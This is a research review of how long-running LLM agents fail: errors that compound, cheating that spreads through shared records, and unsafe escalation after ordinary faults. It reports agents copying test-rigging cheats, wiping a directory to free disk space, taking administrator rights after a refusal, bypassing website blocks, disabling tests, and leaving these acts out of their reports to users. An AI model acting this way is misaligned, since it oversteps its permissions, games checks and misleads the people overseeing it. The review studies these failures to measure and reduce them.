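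The information needed to spot the error was often available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These counts are provisional because a language model annotated the runs and the study did not measure how well it agreed with human annotators.

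### When agents correct themselves

The simplest remedy, telling the model to check its work, had limited success in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. They asked models to re-examine the previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks produced so much text that the models ran out of context sooner and then did worse. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, likewise concludes that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without information from outside the model.

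Agents can get feedback on their work by running a command and reading the result. Rahman and colleagues found that, among runs in which agents made a mistake, the agents went on to complete the task in 30.5% and never detected the error in 38.5%. Agents repairing software were poor at noticing their own mistakes but often recovered anyway, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. A failed test, for example, can show which function broke. Agents doing command-line work noticed their errors more often but tended to stay stuck, because they got less help in finding a solution.

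Explicit error messages help an agent notice its mistakes, while silent errors tend to persist. A query on the wrong table returns an ordinary-looking number, and deleting the wrong folder may produce no output at all. The agent has no reason to look again unless it compares the result with something it knows independently.

Even a clear error message can lead an agent to make a worse mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent building a project received the message "No space left on device" and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the agent destroyed weeks of computation. The build then succeeded, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

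An agent may also change its plan without changing the belief behind it. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents responded to a problem in 34 of 95 failed runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the original error, and agents often went back to the same loop in a slightly different form. The lack of complete repairs is less surprising given that the researchers included only failed runs and traced each failure to an error that had lasted to the end, which excluded runs where the agent fixed its mistake and succeeded.

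Another approach is to remove mistakes from the text the model reads. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted much longer before failing when the software showed them only the most recent turns, and *LEAD* (2026) found that isolating reasoning steps helped more on long puzzles than just shortening the text. But Sinha and colleagues tested models on a running sum, which needs only the latest total. An agent that loses its early turns may also lose the user's instructions, and if a mistake is saved in a file, the agent can read it again.

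### Errors in teams of agents

Splitting a task among several agents gives errors another way to spread, but it also lets agents catch one another's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centrally coordinated team, a lead agent divides up the work and checks the results.

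The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They do not compare task failure rates, which were 53% for single agents, 63% for independent teams and 54% for centrally coordinated teams. Even as an estimate of extra work, the figure for independent teams is hard to interpret, because their members never communicate and the paper counts no coordination failures among them. Amplification also did not significantly predict a team's success once Kim and colleagues had allowed for other factors.

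A direct count of factual errors shows smaller differences. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than single agents, while teams whose members or leader checked the work made 22.7% fewer on average. Checking did not help on every kind of task. On the command-line benchmark, the one closest to system administration, centrally coordinated teams succeeded 28% of the time and single agents 34%, though each combination covered only 20 tasks.

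Because the independent agents never saw one another's work, their results can't show how a mistake passes between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied transmission directly, but of cheating rather than mistakes. The agents in its experiments broke an explicit rule to pass a test, which is different from getting a fact wrong and deleting the wrong folder. The experiments still show how strongly a shared record can influence the agents that read it.

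Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task that could not be completed. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a record showing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

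Agents sometimes copied an earlier cheat even when a reviewer had rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Warnings worked better if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

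The tendency to cheat could carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. As in the running-sum task, most of the effect disappeared when the earlier conversation was no longer in the model's context.

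Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. It rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Models differed, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copying an accepted cheat and reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates do not measure how often such a chain would start on its own.

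Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and that the record shows them a method that works. The second explanation could also apply to honest mistakes. If an agent deleted /data/shop and recorded that it had freed the disk space, other agents might copy the command on their own servers. Vaid's experiments did not include mistakes of this kind, so it is unknown whether agents would copy them as readily.

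### From test tasks to live servers

The running-sum task can show that earlier errors cause later ones because the researchers could change the errors in the record and keep everything else the same. But it leaves out most of what an agent on a live server has to deal with, including a large choice of actions and several acceptable ways to do a job. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. These differences could make errors more or less likely. A live server offers more ways to go wrong, but the agent can also list a folder's contents before deleting it.

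Agent benchmarks are more realistic, but 92 of the 95 failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied involved no action on a shared system. None of these experiments measures how often self-conditioning causes damage on working servers.

An error on a live system can change the system itself as well as the text that the model reads. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Clearing the agent's history might have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

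## What agents do when a step is made to fail

Agents also meet faults they did not cause, such as a moved file, a website that is down, or a missing account permission. Experimenters can create such faults on purpose and compare how an agent behaves with and without them.

### Seven ordinary faults

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents mundane tasks, such as summarising a file in two sentences, and made one thing go wrong in each. The agents ran in containers, which are isolated computer environments. Four faults were on the machine: a missing file, a script that needed a nonexistent software package, a file the agent's account could not read, and a file only an administrator could open. The other three were on the web: a missing page, a page that lacked some of the details the user wanted, and a site that refused requests because it had supposedly received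 too many.

The main experiments used four harnesses (OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code) and eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. More runs used GPT-5 than any other model. A pilot of 80 runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The researchers also ran the tasks without the faults for comparison.

They looked for accidental meltdowns, meaning unsafe behaviour in response to an ordinary fault with no attacker involved. They sorted what they found into 13 behaviours in five groups: searching far beyond the task, misreporting, contacting outsiders, weakening or bypassing security, and reading or disclosing private information. A language model then graded each instance as low, medium or high severity. The definition is broad enough that a risky plan can count even if the agent never acted on it, as can advising the user to loosen a file's permissions.

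Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs averaged two such behaviours each. The 406 successful runs without a fault, graded the same way, contained one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. Harmful steps occurred at a rate of 66.8 per 1,000 steps in runs with a fault and 0.41 per 1,000 in runs without one. The comparison excludes fault-free runs that failed for other reasons, so the true gap may be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion.

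Faults also made runs two to three times longer on average, and runs with a meltdown were longer than faulted runs without one. Longer runs give agents more chances to do harm, but the share of steps that were harmful rose about 160-fold, so run length explains little of the increase. Codex's runs, however, became shorter when a page was missing or a site refused requests, and Codex produced 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims in the GPT-5 runs.

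GPT-5 had meltdowns at all four reasoning effort settings tested, and some behaviours, including attempts to gain administrator rights, generally became more frequent as effort increased.

The kind of fault made a large difference. The table leaves out the Claude pilot.

| Fault | Runs with a medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|
| Site refuses because of too many requests | 92% |
| File that only an administrator can open | 89% |
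| Missing file | 81% |
| File the account cannot read | 80% |
| Missing web page | 70% |
| Web page with details missing | 14% |
| Missing software package | 11% |

The overall figure of 65% depends on the mix of tasks, since the missing web page accounts for 840 of these 1,920 runs. Weighting each fault equally gives 62%, so the mix matters little here, but a set of tasks with more missing packages and fewer refusals would have given a much lower figure.

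The wording of the requests may explain part of the spread. In the missing-package task, users asked whether a script had run successfully, and "no" was a complete answer. In the missing-file task, they asked for a summary, which an agent could not honestly write without the file. Agents may behave better when reporting a failure answers the user's request.

### From a missing page to campus security

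The most consequential run happened while the researchers were still setting up the study. They asked a Magentic-One agent using GPT-5.2 for a text file on a researcher's website, and the site returned a "page not found" error. A proportionate response would have been to tell the user that the page was missing.

The agent instead wrote a program to guess similar addresses on the site. It then tried search engines, one of which temporarily blocked it, and an archive of old web pages. When that failed, it found the site owner's GitHub account, wrote another program to collect every text file from the owner's projects, and read them all. One file was a well-known set of test questions for AI safety research, which included requests for instructions on making a biological weapon.

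OpenAI's systems flagged the account the agent was using, blocked it and notified the billing contact. The matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. One missing page led to all of this, and no human was involved between the request and the block.

Each step was a recognisable way to look for a lost file, but the search soon covered material the user had never mentioned. The damage depended on what a stranger had stored in a public project, which neither the user nor the agent could have known in advance, and had little to do with permissions on the machine. The agent could access the web and indirectly affect the good standing of its owner's account.

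In another run, a site refused the agent's repeated requests for a data file. The agent searched more and more widely, found the site owner's CV and contact details, and emailed the owner to ask for the data. The email tool was simulated, so nobody received the message. With a working tool, the owner would have received an email that the user had not asked for and might not have known about.

### Administrator rights after a refusal

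Two of the faults were refusals, as in the log-file example, where the engineer's account was not allowed to delete the customers' uploads. Agents could take administrator rights in the container without a password. In 144 GPT-5 runs with these two faults, Jha and colleagues recorded 66 instances in which an agent planned, tried or managed to use these rights.

The number of instances varied greatly between harnesses, even with the same model. When the agent's account merely lacked permission to read a file, the researchers recorded 14 instances in 18 runs with Magentic-One, one in 18 with HAL, and one in 18 with Claw Code.

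Some of these cases are debatable. The user had asked for the file's contents, and the machine was set up to grant administrator rights on request, so some users would have been happy with the result. But someone other than the user may have restricted the file, and the agent didn't know why.

One run with GPT-5.4 is harder to defend. The user wanted a single value from a protected file. After the system denied it access, the agent searched the surrounding folders, read a log of earlier administrator commands and found that it could use administrator rights itself. It then displayed all the settings of its working environment, which happened to include both the value and the researchers' secret key for OpenAI's service. The agent never opened the file, but its one-line answer was correct and would have passed a test of correctness.

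### What the agents told their users

Agents mentioned 51% of their medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final message to the user. Some of the omissions were plans or failed attempts, which a user might not need to hear about, but agents reported only 59% of the behaviours they had carried out successfully. Newer OpenAI models reported a smaller share of these completed behaviours, with GPT-5 at 74%, GPT-5.2 at 42% and GPT-5.4 at 44%. In the pilot, Claude Opus 4.8 reported 68% of all its medium- and high-severity behaviours, which was better than average.

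In some runs the agent's final message was misleading. An agent that could not find a data file received a page of search results instead, treated the page's code as the data, calculated statistics from it and reported that the analysis had succeeded. A user who acted on those figures would be relying on numbers that did not come from the intended data. This is a silent error, like a query on the wrong database table, but here the agent had already seen several clear messages that the file was missing.

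### How far to trust the counts

A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, produced the labels behind these figures, so the figures depend on its accuracy. On 260 behaviours from GPT-5 runs, its labels matched those of human experts for type of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and for severity in 89%. Jha and colleagues also gave 150 runs that it had labelled as meltdowns to a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled 82% of them the same way. If 18% of all the runs labelled as meltdowns were false alarms, the overall rate would fall from 65% to about 53%. The second model was given only runs already labelled as meltdowns, so this check can't show how many the first one missed.

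Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code had full access to files, tools and the shell, which the researchers argue is how many people run them. Stricter settings would have prevented some of the acts, though probably not the false claims. The 65% rate covers only runs that met a fault, in tasks where the fault usually left no proper way to give the user what they wanted. To estimate how often meltdowns happen on a working server, an operator would also need to know how often such faults arise there.

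Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found a much lower rate with a stricter definition. They asked eight models to repair software and then blocked the work, for instance by making the source code read-only. Using fixed rules rather than a language model, they searched the records for five kinds of unsafe request: guessing passwords, reading protected credentials, deleting existing tests, skipping them, and rigging them to run substitute code. Such requests appeared in 3.9% of the runs in which only outside help could remove the obstacle. The two results are compatible, since most of what Jha and colleagues counted, such as wide searches and unsupported claims, falls outside those five categories.

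### When a weaker tool would do

ToolPrivBench, by Yang and colleagues, is a set of 544 simulated scenarios, each with three weaker tools and three stronger ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the job alone. The first call to each weaker tool fails with a temporary fault, but a second call to the same tool succeeds, so the agent always has a proper way to finish. The stronger tools always work. The agent has five turns.

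In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried the advisers' enrolment tool and received a message telling it to retry because the service was momentarily unreachable. It immediately switched to an administrative tool that skipped the usual checks, without retrying or using either of the two other ordinary enrolment tools.

In 65% of scenarios, Qwen3-8B took a stronger tool while a weaker one was still untried, the highest rate of any model. Five other models exceeded 30%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

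GPT-5.2 became more likely to use a stronger tool as failures added up. It did so immediately in five scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Because fewer runs remained at each stage, the risk rose even faster than the counts, from 0.9% at the start to at least 2.4% after one weaker tool and at least 6.7% after two. In a trial where nothing failed, the operator would have seen only the 0.9% risk.

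Yang and colleagues did no runs without faults. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, an independent rerun of every scenario, added fault-free runs for three small models. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8% of scenarios without faults, and chose one too early in 57% with faults. The figures for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B were 6% and 63%. Most of these two models' over-privileged choices were reactions to failure. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved almost identically with and without faults. After an error, it often called a tool that did not exist.

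The rerun also showed that the original measure doesn't count an agent as over-privileged if it tries each weaker tool once and then uses a stronger one, even though a second attempt at any weaker tool would have worked. The table shows how much the measure leaves out.

| Model | Stronger tool too early, original study | Stronger tool too early, rerun | Stronger tool at any point, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
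| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% | 19% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 18% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly cautious by the original measure but is the worst of the seven by the broader one. It is less clear whether its late escalations were unreasonable. The agent had seen three tools fail, and although the messages described temporary faults, it could not know that a retry would succeed. But a temporary fault is a poor reason to bypass safeguards, and the agent could always have stopped and told the user.

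The tools in ToolPrivBench are simulations that return prepared text, so no choice had any consequences. The stronger tools always worked, but this can't have encouraged an agent's first escalation, because it had not yet used one. Real faults are less clear-cut, and real agents usually have more than six tools, many of which only partly overlap. The differences between the two studies for Llama (56% and 13%) and DeepSeek (32% and 19%) may reflect details like the order of the tools and the service that runs the model. The rerun used each scenario once per condition, so it can't separate these causes from chance variation between runs.

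Some agents in the meltdown study bypassed a refusal, whereas those in ToolPrivBench only used authority they already had but did not need. An operator could prevent this unnecessary use by not offering the stronger tools, as long as no other task needed them.

### Why a fault leads to escalation

One explanation is that developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that has learned to keep trying may continue after the permitted methods run out. Chen and colleagues tested this by marking the step at which an agent had enough information to conclude that only outside help could remove the obstacle. Agents reached that point in nearly 99% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and a third of the runs continued until they hit the limit of 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough information by step 5 to conclude that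 it could not edit a locked folder. It then sought administrator access, tried to read protected credentials and disabled the test it was supposed to pass.

Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected in the blocked runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human and told the agents to use it, the share of runs with an unsafe request fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Runs also became shorter, but the number of calls made after the agent had enough evidence fell by only about half, while unsafe requests fell by more than four-fifths. Having an acceptable way to stop therefore seems to reduce unsafe requests by more than shorter runs alone would explain.

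The Claude pilot varied the pressure more directly, using a mode in half of its runs that makes the agent persist until it reaches a goal set by the user. There were 39 medium- and high-severity behaviours in the 40 ordinary runs and 52 in the 40 persistent ones. In one persistent run, the agent found that a website was blocked, recorded this in its notes, and stopped. The persistence mode then prompted it to continue. It got around the block, saved the working method in notes that later sessions could read, and kept looking for a file that had never existed. Its final message mentioned the bypass but not that it had saved the method. The sample is small, but the result is in the same direction as that of the larger experiment.

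Yang and colleagues instead favour the explanation that repeated failures make an agent doubt the weaker tools. Some models' written reasoning supports this. After one service went down for maintenance, Qwen3-4B considered the remaining tools, noted that an administrative override could write to any field without the usual workflow, and tried it. The rising counts for GPT-5.2 also fit this explanation, but pressure to finish would produce the same pattern.

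The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 help to separate the two. In most scenarios of the rerun, it tried each weaker tool once, received three errors and did not retry, so it seems to have given up on those tools as readily as other models did. But it then stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately not used the more powerful tools. Doubt can therefore explain why an agent abandons a weaker tool, but not why it then uses a stronger one. The obvious candidate for explaining that is a reluctance to stop.

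An agent may also escalate because nobody told it where its authority ended. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this without introducing any faults, using 76 pairs of requests that were identical except that one version stated what the agent was allowed to do. In a typical scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied, and the agent deletes the rubbish along with the only copy of some passwords. Removing the statement of what was allowed raised the share of runs with an unauthorised act by 12 to 17 percentage points for three models in Claude Code. With GLM-4.6, the share rose from zero to 17%.

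The effect was much smaller (2.6 points for GLM-4.6) in a larger collection of scenarios that also varied the wording, files and other features. Qu and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a careful one, so their rates don't describe everyday requests. *SNARE* (2026) found such behaviour in about 20% of 10,000 runs, but its scenarios were designed to draw it out, so that rate doesn't describe everyday requests either.

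Unclear limits can't fully explain meltdowns. The users in Jha and colleagues' study didn't spell out the agents' authority in the fault-free runs either, and those runs were almost free of harm. A vague limit probably matters more once a fault has blocked the expected route and the agent starts to consider others. Web agents often face this situation. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) blocked the pages that agents needed and relied on the websites to signal what was off limits, as real sites do. Agents routinely broke the sites' access rules, and they rarely asked the user for help even when only the user could unlock the page.

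The evidence is stronger for pressure to finish and unclear limits than for doubt, because researchers changed those two conditions and saw the behaviour change. The log-file agent could face all three at once. If the system refused its deletion, the agent would have an unfinished task, a tool that had just failed and no instruction about administrator rights.

### Whether abler models escalate more

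Jha and colleagues describe their results as an indication that more capable models may be more prone to meltdowns. Five of their 13 behaviours became more common with each newer model from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and with each larger version of GPT-5.4. These were searching the local machine, searching the web, reading unrelated local files, getting around websites' limits and weakening the security of connections. Larger models were also more likely to show several unsafe behaviours in the same run. The other eight behaviours did not show this steady rise. The comparison used far fewer runs per model than the main results, and all the models came from one company.

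ToolPrivBench seems to show the reverse. The two models with 8 billion parameters had the highest rates in the original study, and leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the three lowest. The pattern is less clear in the rerun, where Qwen3-30B-A3B escalated too early slightly more often than the smaller Qwen3-8B. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B are both far larger than Qwen3-8B, but they used stronger tools at some point more often than it did. Llama's low rate in the rerun isn't evidence of restraint, because it reflects the model's tendency to call tools that did not exist.

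The two studies differ in how much skill an unsafe act takes. In ToolPrivBench, a model can use too much power with a single call to a listed tool, which even the weakest model can manage. Avoiding this takes some understanding of what the tools do and what a temporary error means, so ability can help. In the meltdown study, many of the unsafe acts required the agent to write programs, work out how a system was set up or piece together information from several places. A weak model may give up only because it can't think of anything else to try. A more capable agent can do more after a fault, but whether it is inclined to seems to depend on other things.

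Chen and colleagues' results fit this reading. The two models that were best at ordinary repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, made unsafe requests in 4.1% and 0.4% of blocked runs, a tenfold difference within one model family. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the fourth best, did so in 18%. The two weakest, both versions of Qwen3-Coder, made no unsafe requests that the rules detected. They also rarely ran out of steps, because they tended to end the task and mark the work as unverified. Ranking these eight models by ability therefore does not rank them by risk.

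The harness can have a larger effect than the model on how often an agent acts without authorisation. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same scenarios in several harnesses. The share of runs with an unauthorised act ranged from 1% in OpenHands, which requests confirmation before continuing, to 28% in Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. The largest difference between models within a single harness was 16 percentage points.

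## Whether repeated runs of a task behave alike

An agent can behave differently from one run to the next even when no fault has occurred. Given the same request, files and permissions, one run may clear the old logs while another deletes the whole shop folder. Most benchmarks report only an average success rate, which doesn't show this variation.

Agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. A steady agent might complete the same 60 jobs out of 100 on every run and fail the other 40, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of completing each job on any run.

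Researchers can run each task k times to distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one whose results vary between runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent completes at least once, and pass^k is the share it completes every time. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. At 90% per run, five runs give a pass@k of 99.999% and a pass^k of about 59%. An agent that always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest would score 90% on both.

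The right measure of repeated runs depends on whether someone can discard a bad one. A programmer who asks for five drafts of a function and keeps one that works can rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. An agent that clears logs every night needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, because its owner can't discard a run that deleted the wrong folder.

The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time can be large. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code three times on each of 107 planning and optimisation problems. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 all three times. Of the 34 hardest, it solved 11 at least once and one all three times.

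An agent's average success rate can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points across three full reruns. But an agent with a 50% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks would have a standard deviation of just 1.6 points, even though about half its individual results would change between any two runs. Luck on single tasks mostly cancels out in the average, so a stable average gives little assurance about a single run on an engineer's only server.

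Small differences between agents are also hard to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six coding-agent set-ups ten times each on 500 software repairs. Runs with the same set-up and task diverged within the first few percent of their text. Detecting a gain of two percentage points in success rate requires about nine runs, and detecting a gain of one point requires about 36.

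### Why identical runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt sometimes produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable piece and the answers should be identical.

One cause of differences between runs is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. A model's output depends on a vast number of such sums, and their order can vary with how many other requests the server is processing at that moment. These tiny differences can change which of two almost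 equally probable pieces of text the model produces. In an agent, one changed word may produce a different command, and the model then reads a different result.

Variation between runs can have little effect on an average score. *MemCode* (2026) put 1,540 questions to a system six times at temperature zero, and the best and worst runs differed by 13 correct answers. But *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that such variation can change the ranking of models.

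Agents' results also vary for reasons outside the model. A website may change between runs, and a simulated customer may word a request differently. The grading can also vary if a language model does it. *MM-ToolSandBox* graded the same recorded runs three times, and the grading alone gave the success rate a standard deviation of up to 0.95 points.

### Measuring consistency in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. They also worked as airline customer-service staff in τ-bench, where they talked to a simulated customer and changed a booking database. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

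The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so their results may include some deliberate randomness. The researchers then repeated the tasks with paraphrased instructions, injected tool failures, and altered tool formats, such as "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number" or "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00".

Their measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent completed a given task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's score, (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, 0 if the agent completes it in half the runs, and 0.64 if the agent completes it in 90% of them. The agent's score is the average over all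 tasks.

With five runs per task, agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would have an average consistency score of 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and are sometimes very lopsided.

An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The team's February 2026 summary, *New Paper*, therefore reported consistency of 30% to 75%, a range that people still quote. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, explains the correction and gives the current scores. The table shows these scores averaged over both benchmarks. The last three rows give the success rate under changed conditions as a fraction of the normal rate, capped at 1.

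| Measure | Lowest agent | Average of 15 | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of action types between runs | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Similarity of action order between runs | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Success with injected faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Success with altered formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Success with paraphrased instructions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

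### Reliable failure

An agent can get a high consistency score by failing consistently. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, mainly because it nearly always fails. Its accuracy is 13%. The three agents that Princeton ranks as most reliable on GAIA have the same consistency, with accuracies of 69% to 79%.

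The lowest possible outcome consistency score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. For an agent with average accuracy a, the score cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². On GAIA, Haiku could not have scored below 0.55 however erratic it was, while GPT-5.5, with 63% accuracy, could have scored as low as 0.07. GPT-5.5 actually scored 0.60. Haiku's score was 64% of the way from its minimum to 1, and GPT-5.5's was 57%, so most of the apparent difference between them comes from their different minimums.

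One of the study's more surprising findings is that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. That may be true, but smaller models also fail more often, and failing every time counts as consistent.

### Accuracy and reliability over time

The study's main conclusion is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Its overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well agents' stated confidence matches their results. Haiku scores 0.69 overall and the top agent 0.87, while their accuracies are 17% and 75%. The two scales are not directly comparable, because an agent that fails most tasks can still score 0.69 on reliability, which leaves it less room to improve on that scale.

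Two OpenAI models, one from December 2025 and one from April 2026, allow a clearer comparison. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA accuracy | 33% | 63% |
| GAIA outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| τ-bench accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| τ-bench outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |

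Accuracy nearly doubled on GAIA, but consistency barely changed. The rise in consistency on τ-bench is no stronger evidence of improvement, because with only 26 tasks, one task changing from mixed to uniform results could account for it.

Agents also varied in how they reached a correct result. They chose similar types of action but in a different order, which the researchers call a "what but not when" pattern. Princeton's *Methodology* explains that the scores for action type and order compare successful runs only. Some of the gap between the scores is inevitable, because two runs with the same order of actions must contain the same actions, but two runs with the same actions can order them differently. A different order may be harmless when an agent is reading two files, but it matters a great deal whether a backup comes before or after a deletion.

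In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covered 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, agents ordered their actions more consistently. They reliably chose the same tools in the same sequence but varied the inputs they gave them. The study left long tasks for later research, which may explain why the order was steadier. Variation in the inputs was not significantly related to success on its tasks. That would not hold for an agent with permission to delete files, because giving the same tool /data/shop instead of /data/shop/logs/old would delete the whole shop directory rather than only its old logs.

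### Paraphrases and faults

Rewording an instruction reduced success more than breaking a tool did. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing mistakes, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Average success fell to 86% of its normal level, compared with 97% when the researchers injected tool faults. Success fell further on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search. On τ-bench, agents have fewer valid actions to choose from, and GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy. Some of the loss may come from paraphrases that dropped a detail, since the filtering that the researchers describe removed only stray formatting and very short texts.

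Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models handle technical failures gracefully, but their robustness score counts only whether the agent completed the task. An agent that was refused, took administrator rights and finished the job would score the same as one that waited and tried again. Their conclusion therefore does not necessarily contradict the meltdown experiments, in which 65% of runs with a fault contained unsafe behaviour.

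The agents also encountered few of the injected faults. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls but, according to the paper's pseudocode, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only 10.5% of the faults, or about 2% of all calls, therefore reached the agent as failures, and an agent that made 20 calls had a 65% chance of seeing none. The faults were mostly timeouts and server errors, which still leave an acceptable way to finish the task, whereas the meltdown tasks often had no acceptable way to finish.

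The one clear exception to the high scores was GPT-5.2 on GAIA. Its success under faults fell to 62% of its normal level, while its successor, GPT-5.5, showed no drop.

### How serious the violations were

The researchers checked separately whether agents followed the rules. For τ-bench, they used GPT-4o to search the records for violations such as unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong refunds and skipped identity checks.

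Newer models broke far fewer rules. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a compliance rate of 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

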